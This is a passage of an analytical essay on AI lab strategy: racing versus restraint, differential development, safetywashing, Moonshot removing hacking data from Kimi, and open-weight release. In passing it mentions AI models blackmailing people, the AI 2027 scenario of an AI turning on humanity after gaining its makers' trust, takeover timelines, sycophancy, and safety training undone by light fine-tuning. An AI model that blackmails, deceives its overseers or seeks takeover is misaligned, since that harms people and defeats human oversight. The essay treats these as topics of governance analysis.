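More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the heads of several groups campaigning to pause AI development. Guillaume Verdon also signed, though he founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said the signers agree on very little but are all alarmed by a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

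The range of people who signed the statement is strong evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread. It is much weaker evidence for holding capability work back, because the statement contains no demand that Anthropic stop its capability work, and people who want faster AI could sign it as readily as people who want a pause.

The charges also vary in strength. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, but it announced the change and published its reasons, so the charge that it did this "quietly" is exaggerated. On racing, the company has said it would support a slowdown under some conditions. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a June post in which Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its peers agreed and enforcement was possible.

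The dispute over regulation intensified in October, when someone leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill is understood as asking for what is in it, and that these terms were not good.

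After the statement appeared, an Anthropic spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. In the comment Nolan quotes, the spokesperson defended the company's strategy but did not answer the individual charges.

Researchers who worry about AI have made opposite choices about working at Anthropic. Carlsmith, whose model Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to argue against racing, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining to help design Claude's character. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On the day of the stock market listing, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters who were demanding a ban on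 recursive self-improvement.

### Who leads if the careful hold back?

The obvious objection to restraint is that less careful actors will take the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer it by revising the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in three steps. Each row below gives the payoffs to one of two identical players.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
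| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Counting the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Doubting that the winner will dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Counting the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects the dangers already described, and the second reflects doubts about how much an actor would gain by getting ahead. An actor might dominate a rival fifteen levels behind but not a rival one level behind, and a large lead is hard to keep because rivals can steal a model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the data centre where it runs. A very rapid advance might give one country a large lead, but it would also make that country more likely to lose control of its own AI.

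After these two revisions, racing is still the safer choice, because both options are worth 3 if the rival holds back, but racing is worth 1 and holding back 0 if the rival races. The argument for restraint therefore depends on the last revision, which assumes that cooperation would bring large benefits, such as joint safety research and less risk of war. This raises the payoff when both sides hold back to 5 and turns the game into a Stag Hunt. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one third. The exact threshold means little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, but an actor still needs some confidence that its rival will hold back.

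They also raise the possibility, left out of the tables, that human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival. If so, racing together could be worse than holding back alone, and restraint would make sense even against a rival certain to race. This argument works only if a second racer makes catastrophe much more likely. If the rival is just as likely to cause a catastrophe when racing alone, holding back gains nothing.

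Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that will race whatever happens, because they think this case is unrealistic. A state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. A state that holds back can still try to stop its rival, either with an agreement backed by inspections and sanctions or by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are much less sure about the threats, which could lead to war. They also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

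This reply works better for governments than for companies. A company cannot impose sanctions on a competitor or inspect its computers, and employees of the leading companies have described the pressure not to slow down alone. But a company can press governments to act. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the companies' defence that they race more safely than their competitors. He is unsure whether this defence makes it moral to build such a dangerous technology, but he is confident that anyone who builds it must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

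### When only careful laboratories adopt safety research

Some advocates of regulation argue that safety research can also hand the lead to reckless laboratories. The argument has four premises:

1. Laboratories with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious laboratories develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless laboratories are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without a strong push for regulation, cautious laboratories adopt more of the measures that safety researchers recommend.

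If all four hold, each new safety finding slows the cautious laboratories but not the reckless ones. The reckless laboratories move ahead, and their lead grows because more capable AI helps them improve faster. The advocates conclude that the safety movement should put more people and money into policy, so that new findings slow every laboratory.

The first premise is plausible, because better models attract investment and can help with research. But followers can also learn from leaders, which may partly explain why Moonshot has stayed within months of the American frontier.

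Safety work does take time, as the second premise requires. Tests use computing power, and when a model fails one, researchers may have to find the fault and retrain it. A cautious company may also turn down profitable contracts. Even so, Anthropic has become one of the leading developers while spending heavily on safety. Its critics would answer that it kept up by not being cautious enough, and the withdrawn promise to pause partly supports that view.

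The third premise is reasonable when two laboratories have equally capable models. It is less certain when their capabilities differ, since a careful laboratory with a very powerful model may pose more danger than a careless one with a weak model.

The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. Many companies copied Anthropic's safety framework, but Anthropic dropped the framework's most demanding promise because it did not expect rivals to match it. Laboratories seem willing to copy safety measures that demand little of them, so the argument applies mainly to demanding ones, such as long pauses and security against hostile states. Research that makes a safeguard easier to adopt, such as Anthropic's more efficient remedy for blackmail, weakens the argument because it gives a reckless laboratory less reason to refuse.

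## The case for advancing only selected capabilities

Some researchers think a safety-minded laboratory should judge each piece of capability work separately and advance only what makes the world safer, because capabilities differ in their effects and in what a rival can do with them. A model that translates better, for example, has different effects and uses from one that hacks better. Arguments for racing or for holding back usually ignore these differences and treat capability work as one thing.

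### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this approach in 2002 under the name differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, turned the idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies. It focuses on relative timing, because even a technology that nobody can prevent will do less harm if a protection against it arrives first. Climate policy already works partly this way, since governments promote low-emission technologies that can replace more harmful ones.

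To apply the principle, a researcher compares a future in which her result arrives now with one in which it arrives, say, two years later. She considers both how useful the result is and how it changes the timing of other developments. A cheaper way to train models would help safety researchers, but it would also bring every dangerous capability closer. A method that stops models from deceiving their users might speed up little else.

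This also affects how large a spillover share a laboratory should want. The share should be as small as possible if the advance would help a rival attack. But if the advance only makes accidents less likely, the laboratory should want its rival to have all of it, because a rival's accident could harm everyone.

### Above the trend or along it

Few methods affect only safety or only capability. Training a model on more data makes it more accurate and can also help it handle unusual inputs, which is a safety goal. Safety research often makes models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this side effect a capabilities externality. A better safety score therefore does not prove that a method made models safer than they would have become anyway.

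Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a test in which a researcher plots a safety measure against general capability for existing models. She then adds a model that uses her method and checks whether it lies above the trend or has only moved along it.

Suppose that among existing models, each extra point of capability comes with half a point of safety.

| | Capability gained | Safety gained | Safety expected from the trend | Safety above the trend |
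|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger model** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Separate safety filter** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **New training method** | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The larger model is safer, but only by as much as the trend predicts. The filter and the new training method each improve safety by 3 points more than the trend predicts, but the training method also raises the capability of every rival that adopts it by 4 points. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count both as progress, since both improve the balance between safety and capability, but they suggest that more cautious researchers avoid capability gains altogether. A laboratory that worries about its rivals has an extra reason to prefer the filter.

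One example comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs used to test whether a model can name what is in a picture. Anomaly detection means noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data, so that a system can stop or call for help. Models that were more accurate on ImageNet also tended to be better at detecting anomalies, and a method that raised accuracy improved detection only about as much as this trend predicted. Other methods improved detection with little gain in accuracy.

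Anthropic argues that some safety research needs frontier models. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied to arguments of this kind that many neglected safety problems did not need stronger models. They added that other people would advance capabilities anyway, so safety researchers could wait and use the results. Frontier laboratories also assume that others will advance capabilities anyway, but they conclude that they should help to build powerful AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika's reply works best for researchers who can retrain other people's models as well as prompt them.

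### How closely safety tests follow capability

Two years later, in *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues applied the idea to the tests that the field uses to measure safety. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability scale, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking on that scale.

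A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **QuALITY** | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
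| **ETHICS** | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| **MT-Bench** | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| **Calibration error** | Being as confident as one is accurate | 20.1% |
| **Human jailbreaks** | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| **Sycophancy** | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
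| **WMDP cybersecurity** | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests rose closely with general capability. A company can raise those scores by training a bigger model and then present the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Researchers have more reason to work on the problems near the bottom of the table, which get worse as models become more capable.

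It was hard to guess in advance how closely a test's scores would correlate with accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. One common measure of calibration had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, but another, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation. The Brier score also depends on whether forecasts are right, so more accurate models do better on it even if they are no better calibrated.

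These correlations describe tests rather than research methods, so a researcher could still make a model more truthful without making it more capable, and show this by comparing the model before and after. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons can work, but they expect people under pressure to drop them and report the scores of larger models instead. A high correlation also does not mean that a problem will solve itself in time. The figures come from models available by 2024, and developers who now train against sycophancy, for example, may have changed that result. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change.

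### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety research that also greatly advanced capabilities. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed that human feedback could teach a system goals that nobody knew how to write as a formula. OpenAI later used this method to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. In 2022 the company found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

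Hendrycks and Mazeika object that people prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy them on summaries, questions and code tends to make it more capable in general. Ren and colleagues add that some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so a company can get much of the same improvement from scale. People may also reward a model for agreeing with them, but this cannot fully explain sycophancy, because sycophancy rose with capability almost as strongly in models without chat training.

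Supporters of the method distinguish what a model can do from how well people can direct it. A powerful model that ignores its users' intentions is dangerous, and training on feedback gave developers a practical way to teach models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They can also argue that a company would soon have developed such a simple and profitable method anyway, so safety researchers did little harm by going first.

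The second argument weakens the first. If a company would soon have developed the method anyway, the early work only brought its safety benefits and harms forward together. Whether that helped depends on whether safety researchers used the extra time better than competitors did. The method had an enormous commercial effect, since ChatGPT set off the rush to build chatbots. Its effect on the risk of catastrophe is much harder to estimate, and nobody has shown that it reduced that risk enough to make up for the faster race.

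Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested training models on lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of on what users want from a task. Anthropic's later remedy for blackmail by its models is closer to this approach, because it trained them to reason about ethical dilemmas instead of giving more popular answers.

### Doing safety research with a rival

If safety research can strengthen a rival, working on it with that rival requires some care. Researchers in the United States and China already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Governments also sometimes have good reasons to help a rival, as when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks to prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation.

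Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of such cooperation:

- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the defences of a power grid.
- It could let the rival do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a way to break into shared software.

They then compare four areas of research and judge verification and protocols to be easier places to cooperate than infrastructure and evaluations.

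| Area | Example | Main reason for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Confirms a claim about a system without improving the system |
| **Protocols** | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Writes down what both sides already know |
| **Infrastructure** | Sharing a large cluster of computers | Can serve almost any purpose, including harmful ones |
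| **Evaluations** | Testing how well a model can hack | Can expose secrets and ways of getting more out of a model |

Evaluations are riskier than they might seem because testers have to find ways to bring out a model's full ability to learn the worst it can do. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved performance on many tasks, and developers have since built it into the instructions of some reasoning models.

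Even verification has dangers. A rival that helps design an inspection system could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find faults in them. Inspectors could also learn more than they need to know about a data centre. One model for limiting this is the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

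How much joint work reveals to a rival can vary as much within a research area as between areas. A joint test for biased answers reveals very little, while a joint test of cyberattacks on national infrastructure could reveal a lot.

Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, and an area can be low-risk because little is at stake. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident is useful but would not stop a race. Verification looks more valuable because a reliable way to check a rival's computing power could give rivals the trust they need for joint restraint in a Stag Hunt.

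### Removing hacking material from Kimi

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to leave hacking ability out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. The company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning exercises but kept general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". American companies have restricted who may use their strongest hacking models, but a developer cannot restrict the use of a model that people have already downloaded.

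*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| **Kimi K3 (July 2026)** | 33.3% |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released** | 81% |
| **DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model** | 85.7% |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts** | 90.5% |

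The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack needed five such tasks in a row, with one try at each, the chance of success would fall from about 61% to 35%, though an attacker who could keep retrying would lose much less. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have overtaken DeepSeek's model.

But the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3.1 Pro has since matched a model that Anthropic released in June when tested on three new simulated networks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to do so.

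Hacking uses much the same skills as programming, such as reading code, spotting mistakes and working through many steps. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot kept the skills that customers pay for, which also preserved most of the hacking ability. This fits the strong link that Ren and colleagues found between general capability and knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

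Removing a capability should work better when the capability depends on specialized knowledge than when it follows from general skill. For instance, the details of how to produce a particular pathogen are probably easier to leave out than the ability to find software bugs.

### Choosing before the effects are clear

Critics of selection say that nobody can predict the effects of research early enough to choose. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is young enough to change easily, and that once they can see the effects, it is hard to change. For example, the 2017 experiments on human feedback used simulated robots and video games, and few people looking at them would have predicted a worldwide rush to build chatbots. Similar safety tests can also have very different correlations with capability, which suggests that researchers' intuitions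 are unreliable.

However, a laboratory can do the work first, measure its effect on safety and capability, and then decide whether to publish or release it. Moonshot, for example, could compare versions of its model with and without the cuts. Measuring first works less well for a broad idea whose main effects come years later, when somebody combines it with something else. Staff may also take the idea to a competitor before the laboratory finishes measuring.

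Rough predictions can still be useful. It is easy to predict, for example, that a rival could do more with a cheaper training method than with a better way to count computer chips. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing, which is enough to rule out some projects. Uncertain side effects should still be counted. If a project will add 2 points of safety but has a one in ten chance of eventually adding 30 points of capability, its expected capability gain is 3 points, more than the safety gain.

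How well selection works also depends on what rivals do, but much more when a laboratory withholds a dangerous capability than when it develops a protection. The protection arrives sooner even if nobody else cooperates, while withholding delays the dangerous capability only until someone else supplies it. For example, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's model already scored higher on the same hacking test.

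## The case for publishing capability findings to everyone

Advocates of openness see a rival's gain as a benefit, though arguments about capability work usually treat it as a drawback. They argue that if every developer has the same findings, none can get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, outsiders can study the systems, and a few companies do not end up with all the power. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

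When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest work. *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (Kelkar, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht's complaint that large language models have since taken the field into "a world of consolidated, closed development". The openness debate now mostly concerns open-weight models.

The best-known recent statement of the case is Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By Microsoft's count, more than 270 companies and organisations have signed it. The letter argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and would let a few providers control a critical technology, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Three providers already handle about 88% of the AI use that American companies build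 into their own software, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works for Reflection, a company that develops open models.

Many of the signatories also have commercial interests. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Fortune* that wider use of open models could raise chip sales for firms like Nvidia. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. The letter also does not commit anyone to releasing anything. Google signed it, and OpenAI signed later, as Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development*, but both keep their strongest models closed.

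### When a lead becomes dangerous

How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between a leader's capabilities and a follower's, but a rising growth rate widens it. A leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and four times as capable if it doubles every three months.

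In July 2025 Buterin applied this concern to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading company's AI turns on humanity after winning the trust of its makers and the US government. He argued that the second-strongest AI could build enough defences to prevent a clean victory, and that it was a mistake to rely on one dominant, well-behaved AI. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, agreed that such reliance was a mistake and accepted that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right. But he feared that a defender six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier, but he thought making an AI trustworthy would probably set a company back by more than that. Tom Davidson replied in the comments that a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes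 years to build, so six months might not matter much.

A second AI is also little protection if it has the same faults as the first. Bostrom warns that developers who share code may all build the same flaw into their systems.

### What a laboratory can share

Advocates and critics often discuss openness as a single policy, but a laboratory can publish quite different things.

| What it publishes | What a rival can do with it | What outsiders can do with it |
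|---|---|---|
| **Training methods** | Build a similar model, given enough chips and data | Check the science and build on it |
| **Safety findings** | Make its own models safer | Find faults in the safeguards and improve them |
| **Weights** | Run and modify the finished model | Study how the model works inside |
| **Capability results** | See how far ahead the laboratory is | Prepare for what the systems can do |

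A laboratory can choose some of these without the others. For example, most developers of open-weight models do not publish the data and code they used for training.

The case for publishing is strongest for safety findings. Bostrom calls publishing them "unambiguously good", provided that it does not reveal too much else. Researchers published training on human feedback as safety work, and companies built chatbots with it, which shows why he needs that condition. Anthropic's remedy for blackmail by AI models seems a better candidate for publication, because a rival that copies it presumably gets a better-behaved model and not much more.

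Outsiders may also have more to contribute to safety than to capabilities. A developer soon finds out if its model is less capable than it thought, but it can go on believing that an unsafe model is safe. Bostrom suggests that outside critics could correct this bias, and that they may care more about the public good than the developer's own staff do. He adds that an unusually careful group might instead let in people less conscientious than itself.

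### Publishing methods brings rivals closer

Bostrom's main objection to openness is that sharing methods and code brings more developers near the frontier, because developers with the same algorithms differ only in computing power and data. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to build and test the controls for a new AI after the rest of it works. With a lead of eight months, it can finish the controls and still be first. If publication has cut its lead to one month, it must either launch without the controls or let a less careful developer go first. A close race also makes it hard to use safeguards that reduce performance. In one of Bostrom's examples, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept.

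This assumes the leader would use its lead for safety. Anthropic has promised to do so under narrow conditions. If the leader would keep racing anyway, shortening its lead would prevent much less safety work. Openness might still speed up the whole field, but Bostrom expects that effect to be modest. He does note that openness would speed up capabilities more than safety, because safety researchers already publish most of their work.

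Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. Who gains power instead depends on what is scarce. If computer chips are scarce, freely available algorithms favour whoever can buy the most chips, generally people and governments that are already rich and powerful. If chips are plentiful and only one last idea is missing, openness could help a small group take control by letting it add that idea to what everybody knows. Bostrom also worries that many equally capable developers would find it harder to agree on rules for dangerous technologies, and he judges that closer competition increases the risk of extinction overall.

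### Nobody can recall released weights

A rival that reads about a training method still has to train a model, while one that has the weights already has the finished model. The July letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, emphasise that a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, whereas one that keeps them closed can still release them later. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. The owner of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once. Users of an open model each have to install the fix, and people who want to exploit the flaw won't.

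Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Modifying the largest models takes expertise and computing power that most people lack, but one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for everyone. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by the worst that a well-resourced group could get it to do.

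Open weights make some safety research possible. For example, outsiders need them to test remedies that involve retraining the model, such as Anthropic's for blackmail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk. Withholding weights can also be risky. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that some models could concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed.

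Amodei's position is closer to the letter's than the public quarrel suggested. In Anthropic's reply three days later, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never sought a ban. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagreed mainly about the most capable models, because he doubted that giving everyone access to them would help defenders more than attackers.

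### Christiano's case for disclosing capabilities

A laboratory can also tell people what its systems can do without giving them anything to run. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped develop training on human feedback, argued that sharing this kind of information significantly reduces the risk from AI, even if it attracts more investment. He wrote at the request of the evaluation group that later became METR, and wanted it to publish more of its tests, results and observations about AI agents. He also favored publishing small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results.

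Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate AI do not prepare for it. Developers spend too little on security, and governments see no need to act. The researchers who drive progress use the models every day, so he expected them to learn less from published results than everyone else would. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

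Christiano also thought that slower progress now could mean faster progress later. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they invested only millions in turning those models into agents, easy improvements would build up like "dry tinder". Once somebody showed that agents were profitable, investment would surge and developers would make all those improvements quickly, when the underlying models were more dangerous. Christiano guessed that each day of AI progress gained through better agents would slow later progress by half a day. A day with powerful AI systems to study would probably be worth twice as much to safety researchers as a day in 2023, and possibly much more.

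With those numbers, the trade breaks even, because safety researchers lose one day and later get back half a day, when each hour is worth twice as much. Other guesses give very different results.

| Days returned later | Value of a later day | Net gain, in 2023 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | +1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.6 |
| −0.5 (progress now also speeds up later progress) | 2 | −2 |

Christiano was open to any number from 0 to 0.9 days and accepted that it could be negative. The number cannot be positive for all research, since speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. The argument works only for neglected areas that would otherwise attract a rush of investment later.

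Agents are no longer neglected, so even if the argument was right in 2023, it gives little reason to speed them up today. The last row of the table has also become more plausible, because AI now helps build AI. Willison reports that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding agent. Epoch AI's scores show progress speeding up since April 2024, though nobody knows whether it would have sped up even more if developers had ignored agents until later.

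Another of Christiano's premises, that agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, has held up less well. He expected agents to combine fairly weak models through steps that people could read and check, and he guessed that training whole agents by trial and error would add little. A critic replied at the time that developers would soon train agents this way on complicated tasks. Reasoning models do write out their steps, as Christiano hoped, but the jump from GPT-4o to o1 showed that reinforcement learning adds far more than he expected.

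His central claim, that evidence of what AI can do leads people to act, has held up better. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, one of its reasons was that inconclusive tests had given it a weak case for asking others to act. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. However, Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. It is also hard to tell how much published test results contributed to the accord, since by then officials could see what AI did in ordinary use.

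Disclosure can do harm even when it reveals no methods. It can show rivals how far they have to go and help them raise money to get there. Laboratories might also compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities. METR's predecessor reduced that temptation by publishing how many agents had completed each task without ranking the agents. According to Bostrom, capability results show a government when it might need to take over a project, but published code spreads the technology so widely that a takeover achieves less.

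### Partial and delayed, or complete and immediate

Bostrom agrees with advocates of openness that developers who expect to share the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. Gan proves that in one formal model, complete and immediate sharing removes the motive to race. But this works only if rivals believe the sharing will continue. OpenAI made openness part of its identity when it began but now keeps its best models closed. Bostrom noted in 2017 that openness has the smallest downside in the early years, when findings will spread anyway before they become dangerous. But if a developer can stop sharing later, its promise to share is not credible.

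Most sharing today is partial or delayed. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then gave other users access through its servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early use of its hacking models to find and fix security flaws, but The Next Web reports that they do not receive the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing each model's openness on its demonstrated safety. These approaches give a developer time to stop if it discovers a danger, but they also let it keep its lead in the meantime.

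That lead may be larger than public releases suggest. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the models laboratories use internally are far ahead of open-weight models, which trail even the best public ones by months, and that the gap is probably widening. The writer works for a company that serves open models, and so has an interest in showing that they are not the main danger. But if this is right, followers are getting stronger while the leaders still have a strong incentive to race. Complete and immediate sharing would remove that incentive, but it would also mean never holding back a dangerous finding. Neither side has shown whether sharing some findings months late brings some of the same benefit or only gives the leader less time for safety.

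## When a rival's gain becomes one's own loss

Bostrom objects to sharing methods because sharing shortens the leader's lead, while Buterin wants leads to be short. Their disagreement rests on the question of how much an actor loses when its rival gains. Since the 1980s, scholars of international relations have modeled this formally using a relative-gains weight, *w*, the amount an actor loses for each unit its rival gains. If *w* is 0, the actor ignores its rival's gains, and if *w* is 1, each unit its rival gains cancels out one unit of its own gains.

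### Grieco's formula

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco wrote the value of an agreement to a state as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's payoff, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco expected *k* to be higher when the partner was an old adversary than when it was an ally, and higher in military matters than in economic ones.

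Take the training method that is worth 10 to the laboratory that invents it and 12 to a rival with more chips. If *k* is 1, the inventor values the method at 10 − 1 × 2, or 8. The value falls to zero when *k* is 5, and only above that would the inventor prefer that nobody had the method. (The formula also gives a state a bonus for being ahead, although Grieco thought that states mostly feared falling behind.)

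Dividing the formula by 1 + *k* changes the units but not the choice, and it gives a simpler version:

value = own gain − *w* × rival's gain, where *w* = *k*/(1 + *k*)

A *k* of 1 becomes a weight of 0.5, and a *k* of 5 becomes about 0.83. The weight stays below 1 however large *k* is. Grieco's state therefore accepts any agreement from which it gains at least as much as its partner, if refusing would leave both with nothing. It refuses only when its partner gains more and *k* is large enough for that gap to outweigh its own gain. This is much milder than the realism often taught to students, in which states care only about relative gains.

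### How much patience cooperation needs

Actors also have to keep their agreements, which is harder when they weigh a rival's gain as a loss to themselves. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield, political scientists who study how alliances affect trade, show this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma that has the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as the earlier table.

Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects in every later round. A player who defects first gains in that round and loses in every round after it. Whether defecting first is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, which is how much a player values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. A player with a discount factor of 0.5 values a payoff of 2 in the next round as much as a payoff of 1 now.

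Gowa and Mansfield subtract 0.40 for each unit an adversary gets and add 0.40 for each unit an ally gets.

| | Ignores the other's gain | Adversaries (*w* = 0.40) | Allies (*w* = −0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheat a cooperating partner** | 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| **Both cooperate** | 2 | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 | 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| **Gain from cheating once** | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
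| **Loss in each later round** | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| **Discount factor needed** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

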